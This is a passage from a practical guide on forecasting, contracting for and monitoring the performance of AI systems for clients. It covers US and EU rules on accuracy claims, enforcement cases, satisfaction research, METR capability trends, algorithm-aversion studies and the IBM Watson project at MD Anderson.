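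The third row will cause the most argument. A consultant can usually choose a model version and watch for notice that it will be withdrawn, but can't make a much larger supplier keep it running. A consultant who accepts this risk should include the cost of at least one replacement in the price.

Changes can also make the promised performance too low. If a newer model could reach 85% recall at half the running cost, a client with a three-year contract for 70% recall at the old price would be overpaying for a system that still passes its test. A right to test a newer model once a year, with an agreed split of any savings, would prevent that.

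### The American rule on evidence

The law also limits what a vendor may claim before anybody signs. In its policy statement on advertising substantiation, the FTC (1984) requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for objective claims before they make them. A vendor who advertises that "tests prove" a recall of 80% must have tests that show it. If the advertisement gives the figure without mentioning any evidence, the FTC decides how much evidence the vendor needs by weighing the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and the amount of evidence experts consider reasonable. By that standard, the maker of a sepsis alarm needs much stronger evidence than the maker of a tool that suggests email subject lines.

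The timing of the evidence matters as much as the amount. A vendor who claims 80% on a guess and measures 81% a month later has still broken the rule. The FTC may decide not to sue if the claim turns out to be true, and it will consider later evidence that helps it evaluate earlier tests. But a vendor can't make up for missing tests by running new ones after making the claim.

The rule also covers implied claims if the buyer's interpretation is reasonable. If buyers could reasonably take "97% accurate" to mean that a detector catches 97% of frauds, the vendor needs evidence for that too. The order against Workado is based on the same rule.

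### Air AI's refund guarantee

Air AI promised its customers that they would earn a set amount, typically two or three times their investment, by a deadline or get a full refund. It sold business coaching, support services and licences to resell them, and advertised a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. In August 2025 the FTC sued, alleging that the company had told buyers they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months. According to the complaint, Air AI rarely paid the refunds, and some customers, many of them small business owners, lost as much as $250,000.

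The settlement followed on 24 March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The proposed order bans Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and includes a judgment of $18 million. The defendants could not pay that much, so the FTC agreed to suspend most of it and collect $50,000, less than 0.3% of the total. If only ten buyers had each lost $250,000, the $50,000 would cover 2% of their losses. The order takes effect only when a federal judge signs it.

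A refund guarantee depends on the seller's willingness and ability to pay. A client can protect itself better by paying after delivery, or by having a neutral third party hold the fee until the system passes its test.

### An error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. Texas's attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

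To support such a rate by sampling, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, according to the rule of three from the section on pilots. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The company had generated over 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a sample, but that total does not show how many were checked or how carefully.

The figure also depends on what counts as severe. Pieces used its own classification, and told The HIPAA Journal that no industry-wide one existed for errors in summaries of inpatient records (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). That is a fair defence of inventing one, but it is also a good reason for a hospital to write its own definition into the contract, with examples. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and a nurse notices in time, the hospital and the vendor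 may disagree about whether the error was severe.

The September 2024 settlement carried no penalty, and Pieces denied any wrongdoing. The company said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which dealt only with how Pieces reported its error rate and did not mention safety. Under the agreement, Pieces must explain what each advertised measure means and how the company calculates it. It must also give customers documents on the product's training data, intended uses and known risks. These duties last five years, but the state can lift them after one year if Pieces asks.

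Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* (2024) calls the settlement a first for Texas. The state used a consumer protection statute even though the customers were health care facilities. Such a law can therefore benefit business buyers when a regulator chooses to act. The settlement gave the hospitals better information but no money.

### False claims to investors

Securities regulators and prosecutors have also pursued exaggerated claims about AI. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC, Presto claimed the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, when most orders still required human help. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors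 who had put in more than $42 million. They alleged that contractors completed purchases by hand and that the app's automation rate was effectively zero.

These laws protect people who bought shares, so a restaurant that bought Presto's system would need another basis for a claim. A client can't tell from a demonstration whether a person is helping out of sight, so the contract should state what share of cases the vendor's staff handle.

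### Whether strict enforcement deters useful products

The FTC has argued that enforcement can go too far. In December 2024 it banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering any service that generates customer reviews, because people could use it to write fake ones. It reversed the decision on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* points out that the complaint did not identify a single published false review. It quotes chairman Andrew Ferguson's earlier dissent, which warned that banning a tool because someone might misuse it "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

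The rule on evidence still applies after the reversal. Rytr's case was about what customers might do with its product, so it does not justify a vendor's untested accuracy figure. The FTC also says in the order that it will continue to pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do.

The argument about deterrence could still apply to performance claims. A start-up with a good detector and one small client can't afford the tests that a large rival can, so it may have to stay silent about a real advantage. The rule also covers only objective claims, so a cautious vendor may replace "80% recall" with "industry-leading protection", which nobody can check, leaving clients with less information.

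A start-up can limit the burden of substantiating a claim by narrowing the claim to match its evidence. For example, the claim "Our detector caught 40 of 50 known frauds at one insurer" requires only the test the start-up has already run. The FTC also considers the cost of testing and the benefit of a truthful claim when it decides how much evidence to require. It is harder to prevent vendors by law from switching to vague language, but a client can ask every bidder for the same measure on the same kind of data and reject those that won't provide it. The Rytr order includes no estimate of how many useful products enforcement has deterred, so the size of that problem is unknown.

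The FTC has since addressed another kind of inaccuracy in its proposed policy statement of July 2026, which warns companies against secretly steering a model's answers towards ideological goals. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC is generally less concerned about errors caused by technical limits, such as hallucinations. A client whose chatbot invents policy clauses would therefore get little help from the statement. It is still useful to buyers because it requires disclosures to be prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a vendor can't hide them in the terms of service.

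The FTC (2026) took comments on the proposal until 31 July. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) notes that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. The exception is a more traditional case about a company's misleading claims for its conversational AI. In *Public Comment re*, a Cato Institute submission, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) object that replacing many regulators with one doesn't help if the resulting rules still burden innovation and expression.

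### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to state how well those systems perform, whether or not they advertise it. Article 15 requires each system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy for its purpose, though the Act sets no minimum percentage. The same article requires the instructions for use to declare that level and the metrics used, and Article 13 requires them to describe known circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy.

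These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The delay gives standards bodies time to write the technical standards that will explain how to comply.

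Even then, these rules will not help many clients. The high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but its credit-scoring entry exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so the payment company's detector would probably fall outside it. Other clients may have the duty themselves, because the Act treats anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name as a provider. A bank that commissions a credit-scoring model in this way would have to declare the model's accuracy itself, so it should require the consultant to supply the test records.

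### What a client can recover after signing

Most of these rules let a regulator act but don't compensate the client. A client can't sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it. Texas's consumer protection statute allows private lawsuits, but not by businesses with assets of $25 million or more, which rules out most large hospitals.

Many vendors' standard contract terms take away much of what a client might expect to recover. They may supply the system "as is", exclude lost profits, limit total liability to a year's fees, and state that the written agreement replaces everything said before. That last term can mean that the 95% figure from the sales presentation is not a contractual promise. Courts in many places make exceptions for fraud, but the client then has to prove what the salesperson knew.

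Suppose the payment company pays $20,000 a month for a detector that the vendor said would have 80% recall, but it has only 50%. Over a year, the company is $720,000 worse off than it expected: it loses $180,000 compared with its old process and misses out on an expected gain of $540,000. A cap of one year's fees limits any claim to $240,000. The exclusion of lost profits probably rules out recovering the $540,000, and an "as is" clause may prevent the company from recovering anything.

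Under regulators' rules, an American vendor should already have evidence for its performance claims, so a client can still ask for it before signing. The client can attach this evidence to the contract and have the vendor confirm that it is complete and includes any unfavourable tests. If the vendor refuses to change its standard terms, as a large vendor may well do with a small client, a short notice period is worth more than a right to sue. The payment company loses $15,000 a month at 50% recall, so if it can leave after two months, it loses $30,000 plus the cost of installation.

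## How to keep expectations accurate after launch

A forecast that was right at launch can later prove too high or too low. The incoming cases may change, or a better model may make the promised performance look poor. A contract can settle who pays for such changes, but somebody has to notice them first. The client therefore needs a few regular measurements and a short report that compares them with the forecast.

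### What to measure

The most useful measurement is the system's error rate on a random sample of recent cases that someone labels without seeing the system's answers. For the insurer's letter-sorting system, 200 letters a month would be enough.

Payment fraud is too rare for random samples to turn up enough cases. If customer complaints take up to 60 days to arrive, the payment company also won't know its recall for June until the end of August. In the meantime, reviewers can check payments that scored just below the alert threshold, where missed frauds are most likely. If they check 300 of the 3,000 payments in that group and find 6 frauds, the group contains about 60. This 2% rate is above the break-even precision of 1.25%, so the company might gain by lowering the threshold. But the 95% interval of 0.9% to 4.3% includes rates below break-even, so the company should check more payments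 first.

Changes in the incoming data show up sooner than errors do. The client can compare each month's cases with those in the pilot, looking at the types of case, the share of empty fields and the share that the system flags. Suppose the detector caught 85% of card frauds in the pilot but only 65% of frauds by bank transfer, and a quarter of all frauds were transfers. Its overall recall was

$$0.75\times85\%+0.25\times65\%=80\%$$

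If customers switch to transfers until half of all frauds involve transfers, recall falls to 75%, even though the detector still catches the same share of each type of fraud. The consultant can warn the client before complaints arrive. Many changes in the data are harmless, so a change is a reason to check more cases rather than proof that performance has dropped.

The override rate, the share of the system's outputs that staff change or ignore, is easy to collect but ambiguous. If clerks reroute very few letters, the system may be accurate, or the clerks may have stopped reading them. The client can find out which by adding 20 deliberately misrouted letters and counting how many the clerks correct.

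Finally, the client should track what it pays for each correct result:

$$\text{cost per correct result}=\frac{\text{system fees}+\text{checking}+\text{correcting errors}}{\text{number of correct results}}$$

This figure rises if the supplier raises its prices or errors take longer to fix, neither of which affects accuracy.

### A monthly report

The insurer receives about 4,200 letters a month. Its consultant forecast that the system would send 87% to 95% of typed letters to the right department. Suppose the system costs $2,000 a month, checking the sample costs $200, and each misdirected letter costs $2 to put right. The report for June could fit on half a page:

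| | Forecast | June |
|---|---|---|
| Typed letters sent to the right department | 87% to 95% | 162 of 176 sampled (92%) |
| Handwritten letters sent to the right department | No forecast | 16 of 24 sampled (67%) |
| All letters sent to the right department | 87% to 95%, if all are typed | 178 of 200 sampled (89%) |
| Handwritten share of the post | None in the test | 12% |
| Letters that clerks rerouted | 8% | 6% |
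| Cost per correctly sorted letter | $0.74 | $0.84 |
| Proposed change | | Clerks sort handwritten letters from July |

The system handled typed letters as the consultant had forecast. The extra errors came from handwritten letters, which the forecast did not cover. A manager who saw only the overall 89% might conclude that the system had become slightly worse. The sample of 24 handwritten letters is small, but the interval for accuracy on them, 47% to 82%, lies entirely below the forecast for typed letters, so it is reasonable to give handwritten letters to clerks.

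The system misdirected about 11% of the letters, but clerks overrode its routing for only 6%, so roughly 210 letters probably reached the wrong department before anybody noticed.

The client and the consultant should also agree on how to respond to a bad month. Even if the model's underlying accuracy never changes, about one month in 20 will fall outside a range that covers 95% of monthly results, and there is a 46% chance of at least one such month in a year. They could check more letters after one result below the range and revise the forecast after two in a row.

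In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI to people without technical training, almost all participants understood an error rate, but many struggled with the margin of error around a predicted number. A report may therefore be clearer if it gives a range as a count, such as "between 174 and 190 of every 200 letters".

### Why a satisfied client may have a worse system

Asking the client's staff whether they are happy with the system is cheaper than checking samples, but their answers depend partly on what they expected. Expectation-disconfirmation theory, which the marketing scholar Richard Oliver developed in the 1970s, holds that people judge a product by comparing it with their earlier expectations. A simple version is

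$$S=aP+b(P-E)$$

where $S$ is satisfaction, $P$ is performance, $E$ is expected performance, and $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. Suppose both weights are 1. A client who expected 95% and gets 90% has a score of 85, while a client who expected 80% and gets 85% has a score of 90. The second client is more satisfied with the worse system.

In 2001, Anol Bhattacherjee adapted the theory to explain why people keep using software after trying it. In his model, people continue if they are satisfied with the software and find it useful, and their satisfaction depends on both its usefulness and how far it confirmed their expectations. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, a 2023 review, found that unmet expectations led to frustration and disuse, especially among people who already disliked AI.

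High expectations can also make a system seem better than it is. In experiments for *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who expected help from an adaptive AI believed that they performed better with it, although the system did nothing. This effect adds a term to the equation:

$$S=aP+b(P-E)+cE$$

Lowering expectations now raises satisfaction only if $b$ is larger than $c$, that is, if disappointment outweighs the placebo effect. The balance probably differs between systems. A placebo effect can last if users never learn whether the output was right, but users who have to fix each mistake will notice if the system fails half the time.

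### The meeting-assistant experiments

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested whether preparing people for errors makes them more willing to accept an imperfect system. The researchers built an imitation of the Outlook email program with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests and let people click them to add the meeting to their calendar. In early tests, people expected about 75% accuracy, so the researchers set the assistant's accuracy at 50% to make sure it would fall short.

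The assistant came in two versions, each of which got 10 of 20 emails right:

| | Version with few missed requests | Version with few false highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted correctly | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False highlights | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Recall | 71% | 38% |
| Precision | 38% | 71% |
| Accuracy as users judged it afterwards | 71% | 58% |
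| Acceptance, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Kocielnik and colleagues found that missed meeting requests bothered users more than false alarms did. They had predicted the opposite, because practitioners commonly believed that false alarms annoy users most. They suggest that the difference comes from the effort needed to recover from each error. A user can ignore a false highlight at a glance, but a missed request means reading the email closely and entering the meeting by hand. In a system that blocked payments, a false alarm would be much harder to recover from.

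Two details of the design weaken the comparison. The rating scale ran from "never correctly detects meetings" to "always correctly detects meetings", which seems to describe recall more than accuracy. Users of the first version gave a figure that matched its recall. The counts also imply that one inbox contained 7 real requests and the other 13, so people using the less popular version had more meetings to arrange.

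The researchers tried three ways of preparing users: a dial stating that the assistant was 50% accurate, a set of example sentences with the assistant's decisions, and a slider for choosing between more and fewer highlights. In a first experiment, with 116 people left after attention checks, those who saw the dial expected the assistant to be right about 68% of the time, against 79% for those who did not. The dial lowered expectations, but they stayed well above the stated 50%. A consultant should not assume that a client has absorbed a forecast after hearing it once.

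In the second experiment, 325 people who passed attention checks used the assistant to handle the 20 emails. Among users of the version that missed many requests, acceptance averaged 5.23 for those who had seen one of the three preparations and 4.56 for those who had seen none. Satisfaction was also higher with a preparation, at 4.43 compared with 3.86. Users of the other version showed no significant benefit, as the theory predicts if that version had roughly met their expectations. By itself, the slider had the clearest effect, the dial a weaker one, and the examples no significant one. The slider apparently did not change the assistant's behaviour during the task, since the researchers had already assigned each person a version. A vendor who copied that design would give users a false sense of control.

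This evidence is encouraging but thin. With both versions combined, preparation made no significant difference, and the benefit in the worse version depends on a comparison group of only 23 people. The researchers also had to drop the groups that saw several preparations at once, because those people started out with different attitudes. The participants were paid crowd workers who spent about ten minutes on the study, so the results are weak evidence about a client who uses a system for a year.

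*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports a related result from a later experiment with a different assistant. Researchers varied only the description of a conversational assistant, for instance comparing it to a toddler or a trained professional. People rated it more highly after use if the description had suggested low competence, but people choosing which assistant to try were more attracted to those described as competent. A modest description may therefore please users but attract fewer of them.

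### Promising less than you expect

The experiments with the dial support telling clients the truth about a system that is worse than they think. Consultants often advise each other to underpromise and overdeliver. If the equation above holds and the placebo effect is small, a consultant who expects 70% recall but promises 55% will have a happier client, but the experiments don't support this advice because the dial showed the assistant's true accuracy.

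Underpromising can lead a client to reject a good project. The payment company needs a recall above 57.5% to beat its present process. If the consultant promises 55%, the company will turn down the system. At the 70% the consultant really expected, the system would have earned the company $25,000 a month more than the present process, or $300,000 a year. A client that goes ahead despite the low estimate may keep unneeded staff to catch frauds that the system will catch.

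Clients also learn to adjust for low promises. After three projects that each beat the promise by 15 points, a client will probably add 15 points to the next one. The consultant then has to promise even less to produce the same pleasant surprise. If a new colleague gives the same client an honest forecast of 70%, the client will expect 85% and be disappointed when the forecast proves accurate.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the language model researcher Samuel Bowman argued that researchers who wanted to counter hype had misleadingly understated what models could do, for example by citing the failures of older models as if current ones had the same limits. Such understatement damages the credibility of people who need to warn about real harms, and leaves everyone less prepared for more capable systems. It is also a poor way to balance public hype, even when that hype is strong,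 because a client who hears one claim that is too high and another that is too low cannot know that the truth lies halfway between them.

Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, likewise warns that underclaiming can lead people to miss opportunities to use AI in public debate. Sharoff describes an experiment in which 5,734 British residents preferred group statements written by AI to those written by human mediators. In another study, 1,850 Germans who were shown no output were less willing to take part in discussions that used AI. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that seeing the output changes minds, but people can clearly have low expectations of AI without a bad experience of it.

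A consultant can be cautious without giving a false forecast. In the payment example, they could say that they expect 70%, that anything from 60% to 80% is plausible, and that the company should plan its staffing for 60%. The client then knows which number is the forecast and which is the safety margin. To check their honesty, consultants can record where each result falls within the range they gave. With well-centred forecasts, the chance of eight independent projects all landing in the upper half is 1 in 256, so a consultant who gets that result is almost certainly underpromising.

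### When better models make a forecast too low

A forecast can also become an underestimate because models improve. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues report that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold in a year. A client whose pilot failed last December with the best model then available may be rejecting a technology that has since changed a great deal.

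The trend has been faster than forecast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months, possibly shortening to four. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra describes a mid-January prediction that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its tests contained few tasks that long.

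The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

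None of this shows how much better a new model will do on a client's own task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons in other fields probably differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to score. A 50% success rate is also too low for most clients. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model that averages 50% could therefore succeed or fail almost every time on a client's one repetitive task.

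The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Companies that build the models also see uneven results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that two months later OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the company's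 models. Both accounts can be true, because a system that can do a task may still fail at it often, but a client who heard only the September announcement would expect too much.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with extrapolations from METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google measured. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam had to convert scores from a different index and some of the tasks employees assigned may have been impossible, but the direction of the gap fits earlier evidence. When METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real software problems, 38% of its solutions passed the automatic tests, but none of those METR reviewed by hand was ready to use.

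Models are also improving at work that depends on judgment, although this progress is harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

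### When to repeat a failed pilot

Whether a newer model would help depends on why the pilot failed, so the client should write down the reason while people still remember it.

| Why the pilot failed | What a newer model may change | When to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread long or complicated documents | Possibly a great deal | After the next major release |
| Each case cost too much | Possibly a great deal | When the price falls below break-even |
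| The records lacked the necessary information | Nothing | After the client improves its records |
| Experts disagreed about the right answers | Little | After they agree on a standard |
| The system did not fit the way staff work | Little | After the client changes the procedure |

A team can quickly separate the first case from the third by giving an expert some of the examples the model got wrong, with only the information the model had. If the expert can solve them, a better model may solve them too. If not, the problem is probably in the records, though models now outperform experts on some tasks. A detector trained only on the client's own claims won't improve just because a new language model comes out.

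If the model was the problem, the client can work out how often to retest. Suppose each retest costs $C$, a working system would be worth $V$ a month, and the client guesses that a good enough model will appear in about $M$ months. Testing every $T$ months takes about $M/T$ tests, and on average the client finds out $T/2$ months late. The total cost is therefore roughly

$$\frac{CM}{T}+\frac{VT}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest when}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2CM}{V}}$$

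If a retest costs $4,000, the system is worth $5,000 a month and the client's guess is 12 months, the client should retest about every 4.4 months. In practice, it would wait for the first major release after about four months. The guess doesn't have to be accurate, because even a fourfold error only doubles or halves the interval. Cheap tests matter more than good guesses about progress. If the client has kept the sealed cases, agreed answers and pass mark from its failed pilot, a retest may cost only $500, and it can afford one every six or seven weeks.

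Frequent retesting, like frequent checks during a pilot, gives an inadequate model more chances to pass by luck. A model that passes on the old cases should therefore get a silent run on new ones before the client changes its plans.

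## What failed deployments do to trust in the technology

A client can repeat a failed pilot only if its managers will pay for another attempt and its staff will cooperate. Both depend on trust, meaning here a willingness to rely on a system because one expects it to perform well. Critics of overpromising often argue that every failure reduces this trust, both in the failed product and in AI generally.

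People may react quite differently to AI and its failures. A nurse may stop responding to an alarm after a few false alerts while the hospital's managers buy another system from the same company. Research funders may give up on a method that businesses continue to use. Someone who has never seen an AI system fail may still be afraid of losing a job to one.

### What people do after watching an algorithm err

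*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five experiments in which people and a statistical model made the same forecasts from real data. Some participants predicted how successful business school students had been, and others predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. In four experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to see how the model had done, how a human had done, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's or the human's next forecasts would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was somebody else.

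In all four experiments, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it was more accurate than the humans. Seeing the humans' larger errors did not significantly reduce the number who bet on the human. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of results, and the model had done better for 83% of them. The table shows two of the experiments, with confidence on a scale of 1 to 5.

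| | Students' success | Airline passengers, larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 361 | 1,036 |
| Model's average error | 23.1 percentiles | 4.4 ranks |
| Participants' average error | 26.7 percentiles | 8.3 ranks |
| Confidence in the model, having seen no results | 3.04 | 3.75 |
| Confidence in the model, having seen both sets | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| Confidence in themselves, having seen no results | 2.70 | 2.92 |
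| Confidence in themselves, having seen both sets | 2.66 | 2.90 |

Participants who had expected the model of students' success to be more accurate were right to lose some confidence in it. The researchers had told them that it was sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", but its forecasts came within 5 percentiles of the truth less than a fifth of the time. The mistake was to choose their own forecasts instead, because ten forecasts by the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for ten of their own.

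Participants rated their confidence after choosing, so they may have adjusted the ratings to justify the choice. In a smaller airline experiment, people who had seen the model outperform them were not significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. The researchers ran the larger version partly because some similar earlier studies had produced weaker results, and it confirmed the effect.

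The experiments show that visible errors make people less willing to use a good model. None of them varied what people heard about the model beforehand, so they don't show that an inflated promise makes this reluctance worse. Expectation-disconfirmation theory predicts that it would.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people advice and told them it came from either an algorithm or a person. Across tasks that included making estimates from a picture and forecasting how popular songs would be, people without special expertise followed the advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

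The two findings are compatible. People may start out with a good opinion of algorithms, as the group that had seen no results did in most of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, and lose it when they see mistakes. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the choice Dietvorst and colleagues usually offered.

Experienced forecasters relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This matters to a consultant because the users of a new system are often specialists. An insurance investigator with twenty years' experience may reject advice that a trainee would accept. But a specialist on a real project may know something that the records leave out, so reluctance is not always a mistake.

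People's willingness to rely on algorithms also depends on the type of decision. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on friends than on software to recommend books, films and jokes, and patients in hypothetical scenarios followed a doctor's advice about an operation more often than a computer's. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) point out that over a billion people use Google Maps, while consumers resist algorithms in medicine and in tasks that seem subjective.

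Even in medicine, resistance to AI may depend on what people know about performance. Longoni and colleagues had concluded from a series of experiments that people prefer a human medical provider to an AI one. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human only when both had the same record. When people knew that the AI had done better, they clearly preferred it. A better record may have helped the AI here, but not the algorithm in Dietvorst and colleagues' study, because these participants read about a provider's record, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants watched individual forecasts miss.

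A 2025 meta-analysis by Qin, Lu and colleagues, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined 163 studies. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and did not think the task required attention to the individual. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer the human. By this account, a failure damages trust mainly by lowering people's opinion of what the system can do, so proof of better performance could win some of them back.

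### Winning back people who have seen errors

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can correct it. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. About a third chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and about three-quarters when they could adjust them within limits. Allowing larger adjustments made little difference, so people seemed to want some control but not a lot.

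A client could let each investigator overrule the fraud detector on a fixed number of claims a month. Too many overrides would cancel the detector's advantage, but a small number would reduce it only slightly. The consultant can check afterwards whether the investigators or the detector were right.

Longer experience may help as well. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion through Experience*, had people predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. An algorithm was right 70% of the time, while the participants' own guesses were usually right about half the time. With feedback after each round, people became much more willing to use the algorithm. A manager who judges a detector by its first week may therefore abandon it before the staff learn that it outperforms them. But such learning requires quick feedback, and the payment company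 described earlier waits up to 60 days for customers to complain about missed frauds.

### IBM Watson at MD Anderson

When an organisation drops a system, outsiders often assume that the technology failed. The most famous case is a project at MD Anderson, the University of Texas cancer centre in Houston. The centre and IBM signed their first contract in June 2012, a year after IBM's Watson beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Their product, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to read patients' records and the medical literature, then suggest treatments and clinical trials.

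In October 2013, MD Anderson (2013) announced that it was using Watson "for its mission to eradicate cancer". The press release made most of its specific promises cautiously, describing what the system was "expected" to do. It reported that Watson's system performance had improved by 240% since the quiz show and that the hardware it needed had fallen by 75%, but neither figure measures the quality of its medical advice. A month later, MD Anderson's *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) told patients that the centre's doctors would "soon" use the system, starting with leukaemia.

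No doctor ever used MD Anderson's IBM Watson system to treat patients in routine care. The centre spent $62.1 million on it in about four years, according to McCallion (2017), *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* lists $2.4 million for the first IBM contract, $39 million for renewals, and $23 million for the consulting firm PwC to write a business plan. These add up to $64.4 million, so the $39 million probably includes the first contract. The total excludes the centre's own staff time and computers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*.

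The university system's auditors examined how the centre had managed the project. According to Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017), payments to IBM stayed just below the level that needed board approval, did not depend on meeting tangible goals, and came out of donations that had not yet arrived. The auditors also criticised the project's leader, Lynda Chin, for signing contracts without authority and paying for services the centre had not received. In Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, Chin called one signature a genuine mistake but insisted that contractors had delivered what they were paid for, though not exactly as described in the contract 18 months earlier. She considered the project an experiment and objected to judging it as an IT purchase.

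The technical result was better than the headlines suggested. IBM said that Watson had achieved "90% accuracy" in lung cancer and attributed the figure to the state's audit. The auditors had taken that figure from interviews with staff, and it measured how often Watson's advice agreed with experts. They had not tested the system, and they warned readers not to treat their report as an opinion on how well it worked.

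A paper from 2019, *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, gives fuller results from past records, with reference answers for about 1,000 patients:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Suggesting approved treatments | Recall 99.9%, precision 88% |
| Finding suitable clinical trials | Recall 97.9%, precision 96.9% |
| Extracting facts such as the diagnosis | F1 score of 90% to 96% |
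| Extracting the timeline of past treatment | F1 score of 63% to 65% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. By this measure, the system was good at finding treatments but weak at working out which ones a patient had already received and when. An oncologist has to know this before choosing the next treatment. All the patient data came from past cases, so the paper doesn't show whether the system would have helped doctors with new patients.

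Management's decision to stop had several causes besides performance. The team began with one group of leukaemia patients, expanded to more types and later switched to lung cancer. The centre then replaced its medical records software, and nobody adapted the system to the new records, so the system's information became outdated. The planned pilots at other hospitals never took place. IBM ended its support in September 2016. The centre's chief executive, Ronald DePinho, who was married to Chin, told staff that the pause would allow a more mature plan for selling the system.

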